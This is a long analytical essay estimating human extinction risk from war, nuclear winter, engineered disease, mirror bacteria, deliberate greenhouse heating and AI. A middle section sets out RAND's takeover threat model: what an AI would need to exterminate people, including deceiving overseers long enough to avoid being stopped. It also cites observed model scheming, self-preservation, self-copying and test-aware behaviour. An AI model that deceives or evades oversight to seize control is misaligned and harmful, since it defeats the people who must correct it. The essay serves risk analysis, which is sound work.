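New wars have begun at random, about once every two years. Together with the curve, this gives a 43 per cent chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. Most simulated histories included a spell at least as peaceful as the relative calm after that war, so the calm doesn't refute the model. The post-war pattern would have to continue until about 2100 to be convincing evidence that large wars had become less likely.

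According to Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, Clauset's median forecast for a war with a billion battle deaths is 1,339 years away, with a 5 per cent chance that it comes within 400 years. If we extend the same curve to eight billion deaths, each new war has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of reaching that number, which adds up to 1.7 per cent a century. The figure is odd because battle deaths exclude civilians, but a toll of eight billion would have to include them.

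Terrorist attacks follow power laws too. Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel (2018), in *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars*, found similar regularities in conflicts around the world and in the campaigns of individual terrorist groups. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use such a curve to estimate the risk of extinction from biological attacks:

1. There is about one attack a year.
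2. The chance that an attack kills more than x people is x^(−0.5). For five billion people, this is 0.000014.
3. One in ten attacks of that size leads to extinction, because society breaks down or for some other reason.
4. The yearly risk is 1 × 0.000014 × 0.1, or 0.0000014. Over a century, that is about 0.014 per cent.

They describe this as a rough first guess, and every step is open to doubt. The one in ten is an assumption. The curve also assumes that each attack kills at least one person, but in the data they cite, only one of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 killed anybody. Counting only the deadly incidents would make the result about 40 times smaller. Changing the exponent from 0.5 to 0.4 would make the result nine times larger, and changing it to 0.6 would make it nine times smaller.

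According to the paper, historical data also leave out the main source of future risk, which is technology that puts advanced biological weapons within reach of many more people. A crude way to include this risk is to assume that there are 1,000 attacks a year and that their sizes still follow the same curve. An attack would then kill more than a million people about once a year, and one would kill more than 800 million about every 28 years. The risk of extinction would be 0.14 per cent a year, or about 13 per cent a century.

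In that world, devastation is almost certain and extinction is a serious danger, but extinction is still 25 times rarer than attacks that kill a tenth of humanity. This ratio assumes that an attack that kills five billion people has a one in ten chance of leading to extinction. If every such attack did, the ratio would be only 2.5, and extinction within a century would be more likely than not.

### Why the curve may fail near total loss

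Cirillo and Taleb fitted a power law to the death tolls of 565 conflicts over two thousand years. Large wars are so prominent in the data that the fitted curve has an infinite average death toll. That is impossible because a war cannot kill more people than are alive, so the true curve must drop below the fitted one before it reaches the world population.

They handle this by converting each death toll before they fit the curve. If the world population is H and a war kills Y people, the converted toll is very nearly

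−H × ln(1 − Y/H)

The conversion changes almost nothing for small wars. A war that kills half of humanity counts as 0.69 world populations, one that kills 99 per cent as 4.6, and one that leaves 5,000 survivors out of eight billion as about 14. Killing everyone counts as infinity, so the curve never reaches that point. With their estimate of how fast the curve falls, the chance of a war leaving 5,000 people or fewer is about a fifth of the chance the unconverted curve gives for killing everyone.

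The real correction could be much larger than a factor of five. Cirillo and Taleb chose the formula because the mathematics is convenient, and it takes no account of islands, shelters or submarines. Most wars end when one side gives up. A country that has lost half its people has trouble supplying an army, and an epidemic slows as its hosts thin out. The processes that kill the first billion people may therefore stop while a billion or more are still alive. No disaster in these records killed more than 27 per cent of humanity, so any estimate for deadlier disasters is guesswork.

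We can check this with Steinhardt's trend. If a disaster that kills 1 per cent of humanity comes once in 50 years, and frequency is inversely proportional to the share killed, then one that kills everyone should come once in 5,000 years. At that rate, we would expect 40 extinctions in humanity's 200,000 years, but there have been none. Either disasters near total loss are rarer than the trend predicts, or the trend didn't apply in the Stone Age, when there were no armies or crowded cities, and probably both are true.

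The curve could also be too low for the largest wars. Cirillo and Taleb observe that a war in ancient Italy couldn't affect anyone in Australia, whereas a modern war could spread worldwide and involve weapons the Romans didn't have. A world with many private attackers might need a different curve. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) warns that it is hard to tell whether even civil wars and wars between states grow large in the same way.

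The choice of curve can change the estimate by many orders of magnitude. In a forum debate, *Can a war cause human extinction?*, one participant concedes that his earlier estimates were probably too high, but thinks his opponent's figure is so small that it must be the result of an error. Both judgments may well be correct.

### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

Survivors wrote every history of human disasters. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that this makes the deadliest kinds of disaster look rarer than they are. Suppose that a certain disaster has probability P of happening in some period, and that it kills everyone with probability Q when it does. Among the worlds that still have people at the end, the share with such a disaster in their past is

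P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ)

If a disaster strikes half of all worlds and kills everyone in 90 per cent of those, only 9 per cent of the surviving worlds have had it. Their inhabitants might conclude from their history that it is rare. The deadlier the disaster, the more misleading that history is. If the disaster always kills everyone, no surviving world has had it, however common it is.

Critics answer that survival is itself evidence about the risk. John Leslie used the example of a man who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. Had they hit him, he would not be alive to notice, but he can still reasonably suspect that they meant to miss. Humanity's survival is likewise more probable if the risk is low. Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), argues that the shadow does not bias estimates from the historical record in the way its proponents claim.

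Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much the shadow could distort their own limits by modelling how long a species takes to become able to study its past. If that ability arises by chance at a constant rate, their limits rise by less than a factor of two, even if the ability would normally take billions of years to arise. In a very dangerous world, the few species that developed it would have done so early and would look back on a short history, so a long history is still evidence of a low risk.

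Their argument fails if the ability always takes about 200,000 years to develop, because then every observer has a long history, however dangerous the world is. They find such a fixed schedule implausible because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe.

Whether survival counts as evidence hardly matters for the years since 1945. If it counts fully, it favours a yearly extinction risk of 0.01 per cent over one of 1 per cent by a factor of 2.2, and if it doesn't count at all, the factor is 1. Disasters that leave survivors are easier to learn about. If one nuclear war in a thousand kills everyone, the other 999 leave people who know that a war happened. The absence of a nuclear war since 1945 therefore does count as evidence, but it covers only 81 years.

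The "doomsday argument" uses our place in history as evidence about how long humanity will last. If we numbered all the humans who will ever live in order of birth, it would be surprising to find ourselves in the first 1 per cent. So there will probably not be 100 times as many births as there have been so far. In Simpson's version, there are even odds that fewer people will be born in the future than have been born already, and he puts the risk for the coming century at about 0.2 per cent a year.

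This would be a serious risk, but the argument provides no evidence about its cause, and its conclusion would be the same if nobody had invented nuclear weapons. It also depends on the assumption that we are a random sample of all humans, including those not yet born, which many philosophers reject.

### The absence of visible alien civilizations

Sotos and Cooper both thought the silence of the galaxy might be a sign that civilizations destroy themselves. The Milky Way has more than 100 billion stars, many older than the Sun. If civilizations were common and some had lasted, we might expect to see a signal or a large structure somewhere, but we haven't. This puzzle is known as the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

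Self-destruction can explain why we have detected no other civilizations only if almost all of them destroy themselves. If 100 civilizations arose in the galaxy and each had a 99 per cent chance of destroying itself, the chance that at least one survived would still be 63 per cent. Sotos gets near-universal destruction by assuming that the hazard stays constant for ever, so no civilization learns to reduce it.

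In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord question whether there were ever any civilizations to destroy. Researchers usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying several factors, such as the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. In a simple example from the paper, there are nine factors, each equal to one in ten. Their product is one civilization per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, which would make an empty galaxy practically impossible.

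But nobody knows the values of these factors. If each could be anything from zero to one in five, with every value equally likely, the average is still 100 civilizations per galaxy, yet the chance that the galaxy is empty rises to about 21 per cent. A few very low factors are enough to leave a galaxy empty, while the rare galaxies with thousands of civilizations keep the average high.

Scientists' real uncertainty is much wider than in this example, especially about how life begins. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses more realistic ranges and, after taking the silence into account, puts the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at between 53 and 99.6 per cent. With odds like these, the silence needs no special explanation.

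This greatly weakens the case for self-destruction without eliminating it. Suppose that before looking at the sky, someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that civilizations nearly always destroy themselves. Suppose also that if they don't, the sky will be silent only if civilizations are rare. How much the silence should raise the 10 per cent estimate then depends on how likely civilizations are to be rare.

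| Chance that civilizations are rare | Belief in near-universal self-destruction after seeing a silent sky |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 11% |

Our failure to find life elsewhere in the galaxy is a reason to fear for our future if we are sure that the galaxy should be full of life, but it is almost no evidence about our future if we think life is probably rare.

Even in the frightening case, the silence is evidence only that civilizations stop being visible, not that they go extinct. Sotos's definition of the end of a civilization includes the loss of interstellar communication. A planet whose people survived a collapse but never rebuilt their radio transmitters would be as silent as one where everybody had died.

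## Whether any known technology could reach every human being

No disaster on record has killed much more than a quarter of humanity, so we can't learn from history whether a weapon could kill everyone. That depends on how far the weapon's effects travel, how long they last and whom they miss. In 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, researchers at the American research organization RAND, studied this question for an AI that sets out to exterminate humanity.

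*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* starts from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer explains that the team thought people were too adaptable and too widely scattered for any available tool to kill them all. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, so the team looked for one that used nuclear weapons, disease or deliberate heating of the climate. They asked whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse that left survivors as extinction.

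Considering an attacker this strong also helps assess the danger of weapons in many hands. If an AI that controlled every nuclear warhead couldn't kill everyone with them, neither could a thousand people with one warhead each. But if an AI could kill everyone, it wouldn't follow that private groups could too, because the AI might use a method that no private group could.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the RAND team found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The team couldn't tell whether disease was a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out. They considered deliberately heating the planet a true extinction threat and called it a potential falsification of their hypothesis.

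### Nuclear war and the height of the smoke

People have feared that nuclear war could end the species for almost as long as the weapons have existed. In 1958 Robert Cutler, an adviser to President Eisenhower, wrote after a war exercise that nobody knew what such a war would do to the weather or the crops, and that it might extinguish life on the planet. Robock, Xia and Mian (2026) quote this memo in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* to begin their argument that governments still ignore the question.

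The blast and radiation from a nuclear war would not kill everyone on their own. Vermeer points out that people are too spread out for some 12,000 warheads to hit them all, and that there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. The case for extinction therefore rests mainly on nuclear winter, which depends on how high the smoke from burning cities rises. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can block sunlight for years.

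In 2022, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues published the best-known estimate of the resulting famine. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of the possible causes, gives their main results as more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia. In the larger war, 4,400 warheads put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. Hunger kills roughly 15 times as many people as the explosions, which kill about 360 million.

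The researchers used a climate model to simulate the soot's effects, then used models of crops and fisheries to estimate how much food the new climate would allow. They assumed that international trade had stopped and that each country's food went to as many of its people as it could keep alive. They counted everyone else as dead by the end of the second year. In a 2026 article, Robock and colleagues estimate about 6 billion famine deaths for a war that produces the same amount of soot, under slightly different assumptions about food.

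This method assumes that the available food feeds as many people as possible, so it can't produce extinction as long as something edible grows somewhere. That assumption is optimistic, because people hoard and fight. Robock and colleagues add that the estimates probably understate the harm, because they leave out fallout, damage to the ozone layer, and the loss of fertilizer, seeds, transport and social order. But the estimates could also overstate the harm, because the model includes little food from new sources and its 150 million tonnes of soot may be far too much.

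That last doubt comes mostly from Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. A team there led by Jon Reisner modelled a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), they calculated that the fires would make about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it would stay below 12 kilometres, where weather could remove it. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter, and any significant effect on global temperature was small and ended within five years.

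Reisner's team also ran their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot already high in the atmosphere, and got much the same cooling as earlier studies. So the two sides largely agree about what soot does at that height, but disagree about the fires. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces the difference to the source of the soot and the kind of fire that follows a bomb. If many fires merge into a firestorm, a strong column of hot air carries the smoke upwards. If the wind drives the fire across a city in a line, less of the smoke may get as high.

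Robock objected that Reisner's simulated city had too little fuel and too much wind, that the simulation left out the heat released when clouds form, and that it ended too soon. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team answered the first objection with new runs using more fuel. They said their winds, at 2.4 metres per second, were gentle enough for a firestorm, but accepted that cloud formation needed more work. This gap is serious because the heat from clouds would help lift the smoke.

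Other groups have since modelled regional wars. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) uses one model for the individual plumes of smoke and another for the climate. Robock and colleagues cite it among several studies that found similar effects from similar amounts of smoke. They also cite a 2026 simulation of a nuclear war on the border of Ukraine and Russia, which the University of Exeter summarizes in *Nuclear war at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*. The simulation's lead author says that even a small nuclear war there could disrupt the climate and spread fallout across the planet for years.

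Agreement among studies is less reassuring if they share inputs. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* warns that much of this literature relies on the same climate simulations, and recommends that other teams reproduce them with different models.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested, did not settle the dispute. The committee ran no models of its own and excluded fallout from its review. It concluded that nobody knows enough about what would burn in a modern city, how the fire would spread or how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Its largest scenario involves 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number in the famine estimate, because the committee expects a country to use about half its arsenal rather than all of it. A United Nations panel is due to publish a broader study in 2027.

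Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that scientists have been divided by employer since the 1980s: those at universities tend to predict severe cooling, and those at weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in the answer, because a first strike makes less sense if its smoke would starve the country that launched it. That interest is a good reason to check their assumptions, but it isn't evidence that the smoke rises higher than they say. Many of the university scientists also have an interest in the answer, because they want disarmament.

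The dispute matters less for extinction than it seems to. Reisner's results cover only 100 small bombs and can't show that a war with 44 times as many, each nearly seven times as powerful, would be mild. But even by the university scientists' estimate, hundreds of millions of people would survive. Food production would fall least in places such as Australia and New Zealand, which are far from the likely targets and have relatively mild climates.

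Vermeer similarly argues that even an AI that aimed every warhead at whatever would burn best could not produce as much ash as the impact that killed the dinosaurs. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite research arguing that some people would survive even an impact of that size. They think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, and would add to the risk mainly by leaving humanity much less able to cope with something else.

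### Why a deadly disease still misses people

People infected with a disease can carry it from town to town, whereas a nuclear attack would need a warhead for each one. But in Vermeer's example, a disease that kills 99.99 per cent of humanity still leaves more than 800,000 people alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Fewer than 5,000 people would be left only if no more than one in 1.6 million survived.

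People who never catch a disease are a bigger obstacle to extinction than the few who recover from it. Suppose a disease kills 99.99 per cent of those it infects but reaches only 99 per cent of the world's population. About 82 million people would escape infection, a hundred times the number who would catch it and survive. Making the disease deadlier would not reduce the number who escape infection.

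A disease's deadliness might even protect some people from it. People who die quickly have less time to infect others, and their deaths alert everyone else. Frightened people stay at home, close borders and turn ships away. In 1918 American Samoa kept out the influenza pandemic with a strict quarantine and recorded no deaths from it, while neighbouring Western Samoa let in an infected ship and lost about a fifth of its people. In most countries, that influenza killed only a few per cent of those who caught it. A disease that killed almost everyone who caught it would give islands a far stronger reason to close their harbours.

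A disease that stayed hidden for a long time could spread further before anyone reacted. To cause extinction, it would also have to remain deadly to almost everyone it infected, even though germs change as they multiply and people's bodies differ. And it would have to reach people who have little contact with outsiders.

These are only tendencies of natural diseases, and as Sotos objected, a designed germ need not share them. Natural disease is therefore only a rough guide, though a fairly encouraging one. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that infectious disease contributed to 3.7 per cent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. They know of no credible work describing a plausible way for a natural pandemic to be the main cause of human extinction.

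The RAND team was less confident about engineered diseases. It judged that they could probably come close to 100 per cent lethality, and that AI could help them spread quickly around the world. It did not call this a clear extinction threat because some people would isolate themselves, and somebody or something would have to track them down. A single release, however well planned, would therefore probably not kill everyone.

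*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, by another team at RAND, considers what could protect people before a vaccine exists. Good respirators and cleaner indoor air would help against a disease that spreads fast, and a detection network that can spot unfamiliar germs would warn of one that spreads silently. None of these measures requires understanding the disease. The paper also considers a third kind, a "saturating" pathogen that multiplies in the environment and threatens animals and plants as well as people. The team could recommend little against it beyond research into sealed buildings where people might live for a long time.

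### Mirror bacteria

Islanders can turn away ships, but they can't keep out organisms carried by wind, seawater or birds, and they need food. An organism that lived in soil and water and killed crops would therefore remove much of the protection that distance gives them against an ordinary epidemic.

The most worrying candidate is a mirror bacterium, which doesn't exist yet. Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite set throughout. Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shape of their molecules, as do many of the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria, so a mirror bacterium might evade them all.

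In 2024 Adamala and a group of other leading biologists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror cells themselves, called for a halt to research aimed at making mirror bacteria. They warned, in ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins's summary, that these bacteria would probably resist predators and evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants, and could cause widespread lethal infections as they invaded new places.

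They also thought that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. Few scientists afterward defended making a whole mirror organism, and they debated instead where research should stop. The biochemist Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a living mirror bacterium is a very distant prospect and that fear of one should not end useful work on the molecules. Some of these molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

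Nobody can test how mirror bacteria would behave outdoors without making them. They might find too little digestible food, or do well in some climates and badly in others. Some crops might resist them. A bacterium that ruined most of the world's farmland would cause a famine at least as bad as one from a nuclear winter, and it would not clear after a few years as soot would. But to cause extinction, it would have to reach every place where people could grow food, including indoors.

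Mirror bacteria are also an exception to a reassuring conclusion from RAND. Vermeer says that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, which is convincing for the scenarios they studied. But mirror bacteria would spread on their own and have few natural enemies, so an accidental release might do as much harm as a deliberate one.

### Heating the planet on purpose

The clearest route to extinction the RAND team found was the release of certain industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says a few hundred million tonnes of them would leave no place on Earth where humans could live. The team thought ordinary global warming would not be enough to cause extinction, even if an AI sped it up, because people could move towards the poles.

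These gases would outlast any stockpile of food, whereas soot clears within a decade or so. They would also reach everyone, unlike a disease, because the atmosphere mixes them around the world. Someone in an air-conditioned shelter might survive for a while, but would have to keep its machinery running for centuries.

The obstacle is the quantity, a few hundred million tonnes. Industry as a whole could make that much, since the world makes more plastic than that in a year, but a cult could not. A plant that made 10,000 tonnes a year would need 30,000 years to produce 300 million tonnes, and a thousand such plants would need 30 years.

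Nobody could easily hide that for long. In 2018 American government scientists reported that somebody was again making a gas that the Montreal Protocol had banned for destroying ozone. They had detected an extra 13,000 tonnes a year using air samples from stations far from the source, and other researchers soon traced much of it to eastern China. Production later fell. The scientists took several years to be sure, but the amount they detected was less than a 20,000th of 300 million tonnes.

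The heating would also build up over years, and governments that saw it coming could bomb the factories if nothing else worked. The RAND team accepted that an attacker would have to hide both the plan and its effects, and they found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in this. They established that enough of these gases would kill everyone, but not that any actor could make that much without being stopped.

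### An attacker that keeps going

All these routes become more dangerous if someone pursues the survivors. A disease might miss an island, and smoke might leave some regions with a good harvest, but an attacker who survives the first disaster can look for the people it missed and try another method.

An attacker who can keep searching for survivors doesn't need a weapon that misses only one person in 1.6 million. If a disease leaves 820,000 survivors and each search finds and kills nine in ten of those remaining, 82,000 people are left after the first search, 8,200 after the second and 820 after the third. The later searches would be harder than the first, though, because the people still alive would be the ones who had hidden best.

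Combining methods can also cover the gaps that each one leaves. The RAND report gives the example of a disease that would not need to be more than 99 per cent lethal if nuclear weapons then destroyed the places where survivors had gathered. An AI could not catch the disease, but human attackers who tried this might die in the first disaster, quarrel or lose heart.

The RAND team concluded that an AI would need four things to exterminate humanity:

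- the aim of doing so
- control of the physical systems that cause the harm, such as missiles or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it have died

The last of these is the most difficult for the AI. The team thought the infrastructure that AI depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. Power stations need fuel and repairs, and computers need replacement chips from factories with very long supply chains. An AI that killed most people too soon would lose the infrastructure it runs on before it finished the search.

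*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply by the Dutch organization Existential Risk Observatory, argues that RAND had the order of events wrong. Conquerors seldom begin by killing everybody. They show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. Similarly, it argues, an AI could take control first and cause extinction later, by any method and at any pace, perhaps after building machines to replace its human workers.

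The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population of nine million. The country then surrendered. The example understates what the conquest took, since the German army had already been fighting its way across the country for several days. But it is true that a country can be conquered without killing many of its people. RAND's method doesn't account for this, because calculating how many people a weapon would kill doesn't show whether an AI could take over without killing many.

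The occupation that followed is also evidence of how hard it is to find everybody. The Nazis controlled the country, had detailed population registers and intended to murder all of its roughly 140,000 Jews. They killed about three quarters of them, but thousands of the others survived in hiding until Germany lost the war. An AI that nobody could defeat would have much longer to search, so the survivors are a reason to expect extermination to be slow rather than impossible.

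One reader of the Observatory's reply complained that it never gives a concrete strategy, and another that it changes the question from whether AI could kill everyone to whether it could take control. The Observatory admits that its scenario is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it. This weakens its argument for extinction, but RAND's list of three methods may still be incomplete, because a superhuman AI might think of a fourth.

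A very capable AI might also not need the first item on RAND's list, the intent to cause extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe how such an AI could change the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes, and humans could die out because it was indifferent to their survival. If the planet could no longer support people, nobody would have to hunt the last survivors. Humans have driven many animals extinct through similar indifference, by clearing forests for farmland with no wish to harm what lived there.

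### Whether newer AI comes closer

AI has improved a great deal since RAND published its report in May 2025, but not equally on all four requirements.

An AI system's lack of a harmful aim was never much of an obstacle, because a person could supply one. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) mentions free open-weight models as a possible opening for bad actors, and anyone who runs such a model can instruct it to do harm. But an instruction alone would not be enough to make a system pursue one goal for years, through setbacks and without supervision.

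AI seems closer to being capable of the necessary deception. Vermeer had already noted that developers had seen AI that was capable of scheming. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* lists deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself among the warning signs researchers have found in advanced models. It adds that models may behave differently when tested, so a reassuring test result may mean little. These are signs of the relevant ability, but they don't show that a model could mislead whole governments for as long as an extermination would take.

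AI models have made mixed progress toward controlling physical systems. The models that broke into AISI's hardest test network had skills that would help an AI take over badly protected machinery. Nuclear arsenals are much harder to take over than a company network, because their owners have spent decades making sure that nobody can launch them without permission. To produce hundreds of millions of tonnes of gas, an AI would need factories that don't exist.

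AI has made the least progress toward being able to survive without people, because better software alone can't mine copper or repair a power line. The Observatory suggests that generally capable robots may not be far off, and that an AI could hire or trick people into doing physical work until then. Relying on people would work early in an attack, but not at the end, when the AI would have to find the last survivors and there would be nobody left to hire.

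People would also try to stop it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which players acting as senior members of the US National Security Council had to respond to a robot insurgency. Vermeer helped organize the exercise, which was run four times. RAND evidently doesn't regard the physical threat as absurd, even though its extinction report found that outcome hard to achieve.

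RAND's description of what an AI would need still seems about right, but two of the four needs are now closer to being met. If robots become able to build and maintain both the power supply and more robots, the strongest reason for expecting an AI to fail would disappear, even without any new weapon.

### How many people each route takes

Whether the spread of a technology matters depends on how many actors could use it to reach everyone.

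| Route | Who could attempt it | What spread among individuals would add |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear winter | A state with a large arsenal | Little, unless an attack provokes such a state or bombs become very easy to make |
| Deliberate heating | A large industrial state, or several | Almost nothing |
| Engineered disease | Perhaps a small, highly skilled group, if a suitable disease is possible | More attempts, most of which would miss isolated people |
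| Mirror bacteria | At first, a few advanced laboratories | A great deal, once somebody has made one |
| AI that pursues survivors | Whoever builds or loses control of a superhuman AI | Little while few can build one, much more if people can copy it |

Technology that heats the planet could kill everyone, but it is irrelevant to the danger from individuals. If a million people each secretly made a tonne of the strongest greenhouse gases every year, they would need 300 years to make 300 million tonnes. Recruiting that many people would be even harder than keeping the work secret.

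Bostrom's imaginary bomb made from glass and a battery is a harder case, because private attackers could set cities on fire without a state's arsenal. In the nuclear winter studies, 100 small bombs on cities put about 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. At that rate, producing 150 million tonnes would take 3,000 bombs, fewer than the 8,000 willing attackers that Bostrom's guess implies. It would actually take more than 3,000, because the first hundred would hit the places with the most to burn. The attacks would also have to come within a few years of one another, before the soot from the early ones cleared. Homemade bombs could thus conceivably cause a nuclear winter without a war between states, but people would probably survive it for the same reasons they would survive one caused by states.

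With disease, more attackers mean more chances that somebody succeeds. But thousands of separate attackers would not amount to the organized pursuit that RAND thought necessary. Most would release something ordinary in places where people already travel, and epidemics that all start in big cities might miss the same islands.

Mirror bacteria could change this, because far fewer people may be able to create them than to release them. Creating the first one would take years of work by some of the best laboratories in the world, but anyone with a living sample could then grow more. A halt to the research would therefore have to take effect before anyone succeeds, while there are only a few laboratories to persuade.

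## Whether the survivors of a collapse would die out

A disaster that kills all but a few hundred thousand people could still lead to extinction if the survivors then starved, killed one another or had too few children. Hardly anyone has tried to estimate how likely that is. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez made the most detailed attempt in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020). She asked whether a worldwide collapse lasting more than six months would lead to extinction within about a generation.

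### Three sizes of disaster

Rodriguez took three levels of destruction as given and worked out what would probably happen to the survivors. She did not estimate how likely the disasters were. In *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, Grilo (2022) quotes the probabilities Rodriguez gave for her conclusions.

| Share killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation | Probability |
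|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate, as in a pandemic | "Exceedingly unlikely" | Below 0.01% |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and a severe nuclear winter | "Very unlikely" | 1–10% |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, after a war with nuclear and biological weapons | "Fairly unlikely" | 10–30% |

She doubts that civilization would collapse everywhere if half of humanity died. If it did, she expects that fighting over food would reduce the four billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million. One reader of her study thought this far too gloomy, since half as many people need half as much food and can keep the best half of the farms, oil wells and power stations running. Another reader thought industry would probably collapse well before half the population had died, because frightened workers would stay at home.

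She expects that at least hundreds of thousands of people would live through the famine and violence if 90 per cent of the population died and there was a nuclear winter. A reader objected that the 800 million people left would be about as many as were alive in 1750, and that they would have much better crops and more knowledge. He thought even a 1 per cent estimate of the chance of extinction was too high.

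With 99.99 per cent dead, she expects droughts, storms and disease to reduce the 800,000 survivors to tens of thousands before their numbers recover. (One sentence in her study calls extinction "fairly likely" in this case. It is evidently a slip, because her summary and her final verdict both say the opposite.)

Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when somewhere between 99.999 and 99.9999 per cent of people have died, leaving between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. This estimate does not account for ruined infrastructure or a damaged climate.

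These are educated guesses. Rodriguez's records of the time she spent on each topic add up to between 13 and 23 hours. She relied on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews with experts for survival without modern supplies. For conflict among survivors, she relied partly on speculation. She calls the study a first step, "not a final or decisive one".

### Living on what the dead leave behind

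Much of Rodriguez's optimism depends on what she calls the grace period, when survivors can live on the food, fuel, tools and medicine left in shops, warehouses and homes. It lasts longer when fewer people share the supplies. In her study, she estimated that the stocks would feed several billion people for a few months to a year. But in a later interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris 2021), she said they would last four billion people a couple of weeks at most.

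The difference would determine whether billions of people lived or died, but it hardly affects the chance of extinction. Even one week's food for four billion people would in theory feed 800,000 people for 96 years. Most of it would spoil long before then, so the survivors could live on it only for as long as it keeps. She thinks they would have well over a decade. Other leftover supplies may not last as long. She assumed petrol stays usable for about five years, but a reader put it at three to six months.

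By the end of the grace period, the survivors would have to produce their own food. Modern people are often bad at this. More than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition slowly died in the Arctic, where the local Inuit lived comfortably by hunting with skills the explorers lacked.

Rodriguez answers that between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming. If deaths were spread evenly, these farmers would make up perhaps 100,000 to 200,000 of the 800,000 survivors, and they could teach the others. She also checked a popular survival handbook and found nearly all the knowledge that doomed explorers had lacked. Survivors would need to practise skills like seal hunting as well as read about them, but they would have years to do so, and they would have knives, lighters and fishing rods.

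### How few people are enough

Biologists define the minimum viable population as the smallest population likely to survive. Its size depends on how long the population has to last and how sure one wants to be that it will. The original definition, from 1981, used a 99 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years.

Small populations are fragile partly because relatives have children together, which brings out harmful genes that are normally hidden. Bad luck, such as a hard winter or a generation with few girls, can also wipe out a village but would barely change the population of a large country.

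Rodriguez puts the minimum population for human survival at 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. One reader traced this range to an essay by Robin Hanson. Another objected that it covers only the genetic danger, while biologists usually also include bad luck. Rodriguez considers storms, droughts and disease separately, so a group of that size could still die out.

In conservation biology, Traill, Brook and colleagues (2009) proposed a much larger figure of 5,000 adults as a general target for threatened species, in *Pragmatic population viability targets in a rapidly changing world*. American Scientist's *A Magic Number?* explains that the aim was to let a species live out a normal evolutionary lifespan of one to ten million years.

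In *A general target for MVPs*, Flather, Hayward and colleagues reanalysed the data and found no support for a universal minimum viable population. The estimates varied widely, even between populations of the same species. Brook, Bradshaw and colleagues replied in *Minimum viable population size* that they had never claimed a single number applied to every species, but they still thought population targets were necessary.

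Whether the survivors of a collapse would die out depends more on the next few centuries than on the next million years. Live Science quotes the anthropologist Cameron Smith, who thinks a population in the low hundreds can probably survive for many centuries. *World ships* (2020), a study of spacecraft that would carry people for generations, gives a similar figure, but only if the travellers choose their partners carefully to avoid inbreeding. It also describes such a small group as precarious until it grows.

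Rodriguez gives the encouraging example of Ashkenazi Jews, some ten million of whom descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers still grew rapidly. However, those 350 people lived among much larger societies with farms and markets, so their growth is better evidence that a small group can survive inbreeding than that it can survive bad luck.

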